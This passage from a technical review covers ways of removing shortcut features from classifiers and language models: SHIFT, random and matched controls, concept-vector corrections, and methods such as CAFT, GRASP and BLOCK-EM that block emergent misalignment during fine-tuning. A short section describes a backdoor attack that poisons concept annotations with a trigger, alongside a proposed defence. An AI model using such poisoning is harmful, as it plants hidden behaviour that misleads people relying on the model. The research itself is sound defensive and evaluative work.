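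SHIFT estimates how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were set to zero, and keeps the features with the largest effects. It kept 67 for Pythia. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each feature most strongly and the words whose probability the feature changed most. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession and removed them. An optional last step retrains the classifier on the same biased biographies, using the activations that remain.

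A later version of the experiment added a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, and a control that removes the same number of randomly selected features. For Gemma, the researchers judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant.

The table gives percentage accuracy on the balanced test set. A classifier that ignores gender should predict gender correctly 50% of the time. The "worst" columns give profession accuracy for the lowest-scoring of the four groups.

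| Arm | Profession, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Pythia | Gender, Gemma | Worst, Pythia | Worst, Gemma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
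| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The concept bottleneck is a rival method in which the classifier's only inputs are the similarities between a text's representation and each concept vector in a list.

SHIFT passes the random control. Removing the judged features raised profession accuracy on Pythia by 26.6 points, while removing random ones lowered it by 0.1. Retraining alone probably doesn't explain the further gain, because gender still predicts every label in the retraining data, so a classifier with access to gender could learn the shortcut again.

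### Random directions in amnesic probing

The random control has a precedent in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), a study of whether the language model BERT uses grammatical information to predict words. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations, then removed the directions the classifier used. They repeated this until a new classifier could do little better than always guessing the most common label. If BERT uses the property, its word predictions should then get worse.

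Removing any directions can damage a network, however, so the control removes the same number at random. The researchers count a property as important only if removing it does more damage than the control. These are BERT's accuracies in percent when it could see the word it had to predict:

| Property removed | Directions | Before | Random removal | Targeted removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 7.05 |
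| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 |
| Basic part of speech | 264 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Type of name | 133 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 94.00 | 93.86 | 94.32 |

For basic parts of speech, removing random directions reproduces 14% of the damage, so most of the damage depends on which directions are removed. For grammatical relations, random removal reproduces 94%. BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves almost nothing, whether the directions are targeted or random. When BERT had to predict hidden words, the procedure removed 820 directions for grammatical relations, more than the activations have, and BERT scored 4.67% after either targeted or random removal.

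A second control gave BERT the removed property back as an extra input and retrained the later layers. Accuracy recovered fully for basic parts of speech and almost fully for detailed ones (92.68%), but only to 73.78% for grammatical relations, which suggests that removing the relations had also destroyed other information. Labels rather than human judgement determined which directions to remove, but the study shows how to separate the effect of that choice from the damage that any removal does.

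### Matching activity, size and effect

In SHIFT, the random control may have been easy to beat because it removed almost nothing. Each of Pythia's autoencoders has 32,768 features, of which only a few are active on any word. If 50 are active, a set of 55 features drawn at random from all 32,768 would contain 0.08 active ones on average, and removing it would change nothing on about 92% of words. This would explain why the random control's accuracies hardly changed.

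A better control uses random features that match the chosen ones in how often and how strongly they are active. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) does this with 20 random sets for each group of chosen features. On one task, removing nine chosen features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing a matched set left it at 93.6% on average. Several draws are necessary because random sets vary. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023), networks that kept as few as three random directions sometimes matched the original accuracy and sometimes fell far below it, so a conclusion based on a single draw could depend heavily on which directions were drawn.

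Features with similar activity can still add up to changes of different sizes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore adds random features to the control set one at a time until the total vector it removes, $r_C$, is about as long as the vector for the chosen features, $r_S$:

$$\big|\,\lVert r_C\rVert-\lVert r_S\rVert\,\big|\le\tau\,\lVert r_S\rVert$$

where $\tau$ is a tolerance. Accounting for size can even reverse a result. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) compares the rarest features of a trained autoencoder with equally rare ones from an untrained autoencoder. Measured by the raw change in the model's output, the trained features had 0.68 times the effect of the untrained ones. Per unit of disturbance, they had 1.69 times the effect.

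Even a control of the right size can be too weak if its features are unrelated to the output being measured. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), random features matched on strength, at the same positions in the text, had almost no effect on the relevant word predictions. Beating such a control shows that the chosen features influence the output, but researchers often know this already because they selected the features for that influence. A test of a judgement about relevance should use control features that influence the output as much as the chosen ones and differ only in what they represent.

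Random changes can also shift a model's behaviour. When *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) added a random direction to a model's activations instead of removing one, the measured behaviour shifted by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the six strengths, so experiments still need an arm with no intervention.

### What the human judgement added to SHIFT

SHIFT shows its human judge only features that already have a large effect on the classifier. The judge decides which to keep, and kept 12 of 67 for Pythia and 3 of 46 for Gemma. The most direct test of the judge's contribution would be to remove all the features shown, without any judgement, and then retrain. For Gemma, this would remove only three more features than SHIFT did. Neither version of the experiment includes this test.

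Another useful control would be to remove 55 of Pythia's 67 features at random. On average, these would include about 45 of the features that the researchers removed and about 10 of the 12 that they kept. If this did as well as SHIFT, the researchers' judgements would have added little beyond the automatic selection.

Marks and colleagues call their judgements "highly informative" because SHIFT matched the accuracy of the arm that chose features with gender labels. But each arm removed 55 features from the same 67, so the two sets must share at least 43. For Gemma, they must share at least 40 of 43. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence of good judgement. The difference in worst-group accuracy on Pythia, 76.0% against 62.9%, is better evidence that the remaining choices mattered, although the table gives no measure of variation between runs.

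The task may also be too easy to need judgements about internal features. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that removing only the 10 features immediately after Pythia's word embeddings, which represent individual words, gave 85.6% accuracy and achieved 89% of SHIFT's gain before retraining. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, then training a classifier on an earlier layer, gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. On the layer that SHIFT used, deletion gave only 86.5%. Somebody still has to decide that gendered words are irrelevant, but can do so without looking inside the network. The post criticises the dataset, not SHIFT itself.

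### Replacing the human judge

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude received the texts that most activated a feature and the words the feature promoted, and rated the feature's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The researchers compared its ratings with their own on 60 examples. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude tended to miss real connections. The researchers had already adjusted the prompt after seeing disagreements, so agreement on new features might be lower.

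They used SHIFT to compare autoencoders, with a score for how much of the possible improvement each one achieved:

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the uncorrected accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is the accuracy after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. By this formula, the original SHIFT scores 86% on Pythia and 30% on Gemma before retraining. Scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81. The filter therefore rarely changed which autoencoders scored best, but the correlation does not measure how much accuracy the filter added or removed.

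Later work often selects features without a judge. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, selects features by their influence on a classifier trained to detect the unwanted concept, partly to avoid a language model's biases. *SteerRM* (2026) corrects reward models, which score language models' answers, by comparing answers that differ only in format or style and suppressing the features that respond to the difference. Both methods select features automatically after a person has chosen the unwanted concept.

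A human judge could look better or worse at choosing features depending on which automatic method serves as the baseline. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) removed features from Gemma-2-9B to reduce stereotypes about professions and education. Choosing features by their effect on the output worked better for race and gender stereotypes about professions, while choosing them by correlation worked better for education.

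### Concept vectors for shortcuts in images

For image classifiers, the best-known family of such corrections is Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced. A person recognises a shortcut, such as a ruler in a skin-lesion photograph, and a program computes its concept vector $h$ at some layer. The correction then moves each image's activations $a(x)$ along the vector:

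$$a'(x)=a(x)+\gamma(x)\,h$$

*From Hope to Safety* (2023) explains that the two original versions choose $\gamma(x)$ differently. The projective version, P-ClArC, sets every image's activation along $h$ to the average for images without the shortcut. It works at test time and needs no retraining. The augmentive version, A-ClArC, is used during fine-tuning and moves activations to the average for images with the shortcut. Both classes then seem to contain a ruler, so the ruler no longer predicts the label.

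A later version, RR-ClArC, penalizes the network when its output is sensitive to movement along $h$, much as RRR does for marked pixels. Delzer and Bender describe it as generally better than the other two, but warn that if the network's representation changes during fine-tuning, the shortcut may no longer lie along the direction the correction suppresses.

A random direction is an easy control to beat here too, because projecting it out leaves the shortcut almost intact. In a layer with 512 dimensions, the squared cosine between a random direction and the true shortcut direction averages 1/512. If RR-ClArC's penalty squares the sensitivity, redrawing the random vector would weakly smooth the network's response to the whole layer, as redrawing random masks does for pixels. A harder control would be a vector computed after shuffling the labels that mark which images contain the shortcut, or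 the vector of another visible concept with a similar influence on the output.

A correction can fail even when the person has correctly identified a shortcut. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) compares ways of computing the vector that represents plasters, rulers and pen marks in skin-lesion images. Vectors taken from the weights of a linear classifier picked up irrelevant noise. Using an alternative called a pattern vector consistently left the corrected network less sensitive to the shortcut, although the human judgement was the same. Removing the right concept can also remove some valid evidence that overlaps with it, so *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) suppresses a concept only for inputs that meet a condition.

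### Blocking features during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes directions linked to an unwanted concept from a language model's activations while the model learns a new task. One version chooses these directions from principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and another chooses them from autoencoder features. Both need labels to identify which directions to remove. One use of CAFT is to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

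Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, compare CAFT with GRASP, a method that needs no labels. GRASP first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the largest component of the change in each weight matrix, a pair of unit vectors $u$ and $v$. It then starts again and subtracts that component from every gradient $G$:

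$$G\;\leftarrow\;G-\langle G,\,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top$$

A shortcut shared by every training example should push the weights in one consistent direction, while a varied task should push them in many. The table gives results for a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The task is to write insecure code, so a high score in the last column means that the model learned the task.

| Training | Source of the direction | Misaligned answers (%) | Insecure code (%) |
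|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | None | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | Labels | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT, autoencoder features | Labels | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Gradient projection, 1 epoch | Labels | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Gradient projection, 2 epochs | Labels | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | Automatic | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | Automatic | 0.0 | 92.3 |

GRASP did better than either version of CAFT, but it differs from them in both how it finds the direction and how it removes it. The removal method alone makes a difference. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, ordinary fine-tuning produced 2.7% misaligned answers. Removing GRASP's direction from the activations reduced this to 1.3%, and removing it from the gradients reduced it to 0.5%. The gradient projection rows in the table better isolate the effect of the direction. There, the direction came from the difference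 between answers that a judge labelled aligned and misaligned, and it was no better than the automatic direction at preventing misalignment.

These arms therefore show that removing a suitable direction works, and that labels are not essential for finding one. They do not compare good labels with worthless ones. A random pair of vectors would again be too weak a control, because for a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix it would remove on average one 25-millionth of the gradient's squared size. The second-largest component of the weight change would be a fairer control. The largest component could be part of the task, so a person may still be needed. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting that component before deciding whether to remove it.

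In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested their choice of features more directly. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training on bad financial advice and listed the autoencoder features whose activity had changed most. They then strengthened or weakened these features one at a time and kept 20 that could both cause misaligned answers in the original model and reduce them in the misaligned one. A language model rated the answers, and nobody judged what the features meant.

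For a feature that rises with misalignment, the method adds a penalty proportional to

$$\max\big(z^{\text{new}}-z^{\text{base}},\,0\big)^2$$

where $z$ is the feature's activity in the model being trained and in a frozen copy of the original. For features that fall with misalignment, the sign is reversed. Without the penalty, 40% of answers to held-out questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. When the researchers also froze the layers above the penalised one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with little added incoherence.

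Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment. The autoencoder has about 131,000 features, and if the random ones barely change during training, their penalty stays near zero, as with an empty mask. A more demanding control penalised the 20 features whose activity had changed most, without testing whether they caused misalignment. This achieved only part of the reduction, so the causal tests helped. Shuffling which features were penalised for rising and which for falling also weakened the effect. Training with 20 features that a person picked from the same list could show what human judgement adds.

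All these comparisons stopped after one epoch. With longer training, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. The researchers found new features in the same layer that could now produce misalignment, and blocking these together with the original 20 kept it lower.

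## Deliberately wrong feedback and honest annotator mistakes

People who mark images or text sometimes make mistakes, so a useful correction method should still work when some of the marks are wrong. In the inverted control, where every mark is wrong, a fall in accuracy counts in the method's favour. These requirements are compatible because correct marks can outweigh a few wrong ones, but the inverted control has no correct marks.

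### Accuracy as the share of wrong marks grows

Researchers can check both requirements by inverting the masks on a growing share of the training images and plotting the score, as in the earlier curves for missing and random masks. The figures below are invented and continue the earlier example of a lesion classifier that scores 60% without correction and 80% with correct masks.

| Images with inverted masks | Ignores the marks (%) | Uses the marks robustly (%) | Collapses (%) |
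|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 10% | 80 | 80 | 66 |
| 25% | 80 | 78 | 57 |
| 50% | 80 | 66 | 52 |
| 100% | 80 | 52 | 52 |

With perfect marks, the three methods look identical. The last row shows that the first method's 20-point gain does not depend on what people marked. The other two methods differ only in the rows in between. The third method uses the marks, but it is already worse than no correction when a quarter of them are wrong.

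A published example of the first curve comes from relation extraction, the task of finding how two things in a text are related. *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) reports that randomly corrupting written explanations did not significantly change their effect. Extra text that a program generated without annotations worked about as well.

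Many experiments with wrong annotations stop at noise levels too low to show whether a model uses the annotations robustly or ignores them. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) studies concept bottleneck models, which choose a label using only the concepts they detect in an input. The researchers flipped each concept annotation in the training data with a probability $p$ between 0.1 and 0.4. Models trained with their new loss held up much better than models trained with the usual one, and the noise hardly affected some of them even at $p=0.4$. But if a concept is present in half the images, the noisy annotations have a correlation of $1-2p$ with the true ones, which is still 0.2 at $p=0.4$. The annotations lose all information only at $p=0.5$ and are fully inverted at $p=1$. The models trained with the new loss also tended to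 predict the concepts more accurately, so they were probably using the annotations.

Later corrections may not undo the damage from annotation errors. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), researchers trained models on noisy concept annotations and then corrected their concept predictions at test time. The noisier the training data, the less these corrections helped. Even with every concept corrected, the models were less accurate than models trained on cleaner data and corrected in the same way.

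### Random marks and inverted marks

A small linear model shows why the kind of error matters as much as the amount. It has one valid feature and one shortcut, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$, and both always match the label in training. The model can therefore fit the labels with any weights $a_v$ and $a_s$ that add up to 1, and a gradient penalty decides between them. If a share $w$ of the examples has inverted masks, the average penalty is proportional to

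$$(1-w)\,a_s^2+w\,a_v^2$$

This is smallest when $a_s=w$, so the shortcut's weight equals the share of inverted masks. Suppose the wrong masks are random instead and mark each feature with probability one half. The average penalty is then proportional to

$$\Big(1-\frac{w}{2}\Big)a_s^2+\frac{w}{2}\,a_v^2$$

and the best weight on the shortcut is only $w/2$.

In the test, the shortcut matches the label half the time, and the model's score includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracy is

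$$\tfrac12\,\Phi(2)+\tfrac12\,\Phi\big(2(1-2a_s)\big)$$

| Examples with wrong masks | Shortcut weight, random | Accuracy, random (%) | Shortcut weight, inverted | Accuracy, inverted (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | 97.7 | 0 | 97.7 |
| 25% | 0.125 | 95.5 | 0.25 | 90.9 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 90.9 | 0.5 | 73.9 |
| 75% | 0.375 | 83.4 | 0.75 | 56.8 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 73.9 | 1 | 50.0 |

Random masks affect both features equally, so even when all the masks are random, the model gives the two features equal weight. Inverted masks push the model towards the shortcut until it uses only that. Honest mistakes can resemble either kind of mask, but occasional slips are closer to random masks.

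### When a fall in accuracy is good evidence

Suppose the uncorrected version of this model gives both features equal weight and scores 73.9%. Fully random masks leave its accuracy unchanged, and fully inverted masks lower it to 50%. We would expect both results from a method that uses the masks, but the unchanged accuracy could have many other explanations. For example, the penalty may be too weak to have any effect, or a bug may prevent the program from reading the masks.

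A method might also respond only to a mask's outline, for example by suppressing whichever side has the smaller area. On the decoy digits, this method would remove the grey square with correct masks and achieve little with scattered random marks, so it would pass the random control. With inverted masks it would still remove the square, although the marks now mean it should be kept. If inverted masks instead make the model perform worse than the uncorrected one, the drop is much harder to explain unless the marks pushed the model towards the shortcut.

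The inverted control is uninformative if the uncorrected model already relies entirely on the shortcut. In the example, this model would score 50% with or without inverted masks, while random masks would raise accuracy to 73.9% by evening out the weights. A researcher could conclude that the method ignores the marks, even though it is the same method as before. The better evidence here is that correct masks give accuracy 23.8 points higher than random ones.

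This can happen in practice. Ghitu and colleagues planted a shortcut in a set of film reviews, and the uncorrected model's accuracy was 50.0% on average across the test groups and 0.1% in the worst group. Inverted feedback could hardly have made the model more dependent on the shortcut. One solution is to plant a shortcut that matches the label in only some of the training examples, so that the uncorrected model still uses valid evidence. However, a lack of room to get worse cannot explain a rise in accuracy, such as the one seen with inverted marks in the VQA experiments.

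A fall in accuracy can also be misleading, because training may have broken down, as it seems to have done for RBR with arbitrary masks. Comparing accuracy on test examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and on those where it disagrees helps to detect this. With fully inverted masks, the linear model scores 97.7% on the first group and 2.3% on the second, while a model that guesses at random scores 50% on both.

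Even correct feedback can lower accuracy. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to mark irrelevant concepts in bird classifiers, such as those describing the background. Removing the marked concepts from a model with roughly 10 to 30 concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9%. In a model with 100 to 200 concepts, accuracy rose from 71.9% to 74.4%. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the smaller model relied so heavily on background concepts that it had learned little else. When they used the same marks to reweight and alter the training images, the smaller model's worst-group accuracy rose to 51.9%, though with a standard deviation of 16 points.

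### A theory of teachers who make mistakes

How much harm can a limited number of wrong explanations do? There are exact answers for a simpler setting called discriminative feature feedback, which Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, introduced. Learning proceeds in rounds:

1. A new example arrives.
2. The learner predicts its label and justifies the prediction with an earlier example that had the same label.
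3. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and a feature that is true of the new example but false of the earlier one.

For instance, the learner might call a dolphin a fish because a halibut was a fish. The teacher could reply that a dolphin is a mammal and has no gills.

The theory assumes that the examples form $m$ groups, each with a single label, and that one feature is enough to separate any two groups with different labels. The learner builds a rule for each group and adds a condition to it after each correction. Each group must be separated from at most $m-1$ others, so the learner makes at most about $m^2$ mistakes in total, even if there are infinitely many possible features.

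*Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) drops the assumption of a perfect teacher and allows up to $k$ exceptions, which may be errors or odd cases such as the platypus. Treating the exceptions as correct and adding groups to fit them can go badly wrong, because with $d$ features, a single exception can turn one group into at least $d+1$.

Their algorithm instead waits until the teacher has given the same feature against the same rule $s+1$ times before adding a condition. Here $s$ is the largest number of exceptions that involve the same feature and the same valid earlier example. The algorithm also deletes rules that attract too many conflicting corrections. It makes at most

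$$(m+k)\big((s+1)(m-1)+k+2\big)$$

mistakes. Scattered human errors should give a small $s$, while someone who coordinates the errors could make $s$ as large as $k$.

Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found a simpler algorithm with a lower bound on mistakes. It adds every condition immediately, but deletes a rule once it has $m$ conditions, because a correct rule never needs that many. An exception can either create a faulty rule or spoil an existing one, but not both. The algorithm therefore creates at most $m+k$ rules and deletes at most $k$ of them. A deleted rule costs $m$ mistakes and any other at most $m-1$, which gives a total of at most

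$$m(m-1)+mk$$

If every group has a different label, a randomised algorithm makes at most $2m(m-1)+6k$ mistakes on average. The table gives these upper limits for ten groups.

| Exceptions | Dasgupta and Sabato, $s=1$ | Dasgupta and Sabato, $s=k$ | Sabato | Sabato, different labels |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 375 | 915 | 140 | 210 |
| 100 | 13,200 | 111,210 | 1,090 | 780 |

These guarantees are consistent with the robust curve described earlier. With ten groups and 1,000 examples, Sabato's general limit on mistakes is below 1,000 only if there are at most 90 exceptions. The theory therefore guarantees tolerance of occasional errors, but not of a teacher who is always wrong.

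If exceptions occur at random at a constant rate, the same limit allows a long-run mistake rate of up to $m$ times that rate. With ten groups and 1% exceptions, this is 10%. Sabato also proves that another algorithm can reduce the mistake rate to the exception rate, but it requires too much computation to be practical.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) drops the assumption about groups. Let $d$ be the smallest number of mistakes that an algorithm can guarantee with a perfect teacher. If such an algorithm makes more than $d$ mistakes, the teacher must have made an error, so the learner can restart it. With $k$ exceptions, this strategy makes at most $(k+1)d+k$ mistakes. For some problems, no algorithm can guarantee fewer than $(k+1)d-k-2$, so each exception can add nearly $d$ mistakes. When a learner receives only labels and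 there are many exceptions, each one adds little more than one mistake.

Informative feedback can therefore be fragile. In one of their examples, each input is an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, and the label is the digit at some unknown position. From labels alone, an opponent can force a mistake in every round. With feature feedback, the first correction reveals the position, and the learner makes no further mistakes. But if that correction is false, the learner adopts the wrong position. Teso and colleagues also note informally that explanations can contain much more information than labels, so noise in them can have several kinds of effect.

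An exception does not always lead to so many extra mistakes. In the problem with $m$ groups, $d$ is of order $m^2$, but an exception causes Sabato's algorithm to make only about $m$ more mistakes. It is an open question what determines this number in general. None of these results applies directly to a neural network with an explanation penalty, because they concern features that are either true or false and teachers who respond to one mistake at a time.

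### Poisoned annotations

An attacker can choose wrong annotations that do harm without lowering overall accuracy. *CAT* (2024) describes such an attack on concept bottleneck models. The attacker changes the concept annotations of some training examples so that the model learns to link an unusual combination of concepts, called a trigger, to a label the attacker chooses. The model behaves normally unless the trigger is present. In the paper's main version of the attack, the attacker also changes the labels of the altered examples, so the damage does not come from wrong concept annotations alone. *Guarding the Gate* (2024) proposes a defence called ConceptGuard.

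The inverted control would not detect this kind of weakness. It changes all the feedback and checks whether average accuracy falls, while a successful attack changes a small part of the feedback and leaves the average almost the same. A method must respond to its annotations to pass the control, so it can pass and still be easy to poison.

### How accurately people mark regions

Many experiments, including the early tests of CAIPI in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), simulate annotators who never make a mistake. The survey *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) warns that simulated results may not carry over to real people, who make mistakes and may get interrupted or frustrated.

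In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) gave 713 people a task modelled on explanatory interactive learning. Participants saw blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly showed which part of the image a classifier had used, though there was no classifier. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face, and could not change its size. The researchers tested whether the order of correct and wrong boxes affects the feedback, since seeing many errors early might make people distrust a model for the rest of the session.

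In the first experiment, 359 participants each judged 40 images, and 60% of the boxes were correct overall. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. In the second experiment, 354 participants completed two sessions of 40 images, with a fake model update in between. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone.

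Order made very little difference. The average overlap between participants' boxes and the true ones was 75% or 76% in every group in the first experiment, and 78% in every group in the second session of the second experiment. The clearest order effect was on difficult images with a wrong box, where the boxes of participants who had seen more errors early overlapped with the wrong one by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. This effect did not carry over from one session to the next. Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a significant problem for explanatory interactive learning.

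Image difficulty mattered far more. In the first experiment, participants' boxes overlapped with the true box by 88% on easy images and 62% on difficult ones. The overlap was 80% when the model's box was correct and 69% when it was wrong. On difficult images where the model's box was correct, participants' boxes overlapped with it by only 67% on average, so some people moved boxes that were already right.

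Annotators seem to have copied some of their mistakes from the model. Half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the face and the other half missed it completely, so perfect answers would have overlapped with the wrong boxes by 12.5% on average. The actual overlap was 14% on easy images but 22% on difficult ones. People who could not find the face may sometimes have just confirmed the box. In real training, these mistakes would be worse than random ones because they would mark as correct the evidence that the model was already wrongly using.

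The averages do not show how often people marked a completely wrong region. An overlap of 62% could mean that everyone was slightly off, or that more than a third of the boxes missed the face. Some methods allow for slightly inaccurate marks. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses one called RES, which assumes that people draw imprecise outlines and leave out parts of the relevant region, but this does not protect it against marks on the wrong object.

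Careful annotators may also disagree about which region is relevant. For *RADAR* (2025), annotators corrected a language model's suggestions about which parts of a chart support an answer. They agreed closely on whether the written reasoning was valid, but their regions had an intersection over union of only 0.5. This measure divides the area that two regions share by the total area they cover, so at 0.5, two boxes of equal size share two thirds of their area. Agreement rose to between 0.56 and 0.64 when annotators marked the evidence for each reasoning step. Annotators can disagree without making an error, since several parts of a chart may support the same answer.

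Teso and colleagues recommend guiding annotators and letting them recheck examples that the program flags as possibly wrong. Ratings of the explanations might help find these examples. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), participants who rejected a model's prediction tended to rate its explanation higher when the prediction was correct. The difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.10$), so this is only weak evidence that a high rating can help identify a mistaken correction.

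## What a passed or failed check says about trust

Correcting a model through its explanations is meant to make it easier to trust as well as more accurate. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting argue that trust in a machine depends on its competence, whether people can understand it, and whether they can quickly take control when something goes wrong. Users can judge competence by watching the model's predictions over time. Explanations are supposed to help users understand the model, and corrections are supposed to let them control it.

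For the lesion classifier that relies on coloured patches, the full argument runs as follows:

1. The heat map shows the dermatologist what the network uses.
2. The dermatologist sees that it uses the patch and correctly marks the patch as irrelevant.
3. Training on this mark makes the network use the lesion instead.
4. A network that uses the lesion will also be right about new patients.

If all of this is true, the dermatologist has a good reason to rely on the corrected network.

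### What a failed check removes

Researchers usually treat a rise in accuracy as evidence that training on human marks changed the reasons for a network's predictions. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a method uses the content of the marks. If a large gain occurs in 95% of experiments with methods that use the content and in 5% with methods that don't, seeing the gain raises that probability to 95%. A failed check shows that methods that ignore the content produce the gain too. If they also do so in 95% of experiments, seeing the gain leaves the probability at 50%.

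The rest of the argument can still hold. The heat map may be faithful, the dermatologist may be right about the patch, and a network that used the lesion might well do better on new patients. The corrected model may also be more accurate than before. HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP by about 8 percentage points, but that gain is not evidence that the network learned anything from people's knowledge of the photographs.

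The marks may have had some effect even when a check fails. In the VQA experiments, human marks made the networks rely slightly more on the relevant regions without making more answers correct overall, so this kind of effect has to be tested separately.

A passed check shows that the content of the marks affected what the researchers measured. If they measured the heat map, the network's predictions may still depend on the shortcut. If they measured accuracy, the correction may have weakened the shortcut without removing it.

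### Heat maps and accuracy on chest X-rays

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested whether correcting the heat map and improving the predictions occur together. They trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two archives. In training, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from one archive, and in the test, 90% came from the other. In a second task, detecting pneumonia, the direction from which the X-ray was taken was a similar shortcut.

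The researchers compared several ways of using masks of the relevant region. RRR and GradMask penalise input gradients outside the mask. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalises differences between the network's internal activations for the shuffled and original images. An adversarial method also aims to make the two sets of activations match, using a second network trained to tell them apart. The simplest method just trains on the shuffled images.

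The table gives averages over ten runs. AUC measures how well a network ranks ill patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Overlap is the intersection over union between the mask and the strongest input gradients.

| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Uncorrected | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
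| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff had the highest average AUC, although its overlap was slightly lower than the uncorrected model's. GradMask had the best overlap but detected pneumonia no better than chance, so anyone choosing between the two by their heat maps would pick the worse classifier. On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures, but the network with the highest AUC was trained on shuffled backgrounds, and its maps highlighted the patient's shoulder even more than the uncorrected model's did.

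GradMask's result on pneumonia may be less contradictory than it looks. The uncorrected network had an AUC of 0.20 because the shortcut had reversed, which made its predictions systematically wrong. GradMask raised the AUC to 0.49, but it may have done so by making the network rely less on the shortcut, without teaching it to recognise pneumonia. If so, the better map reflected a real change in the network, though the change would not help a patient.

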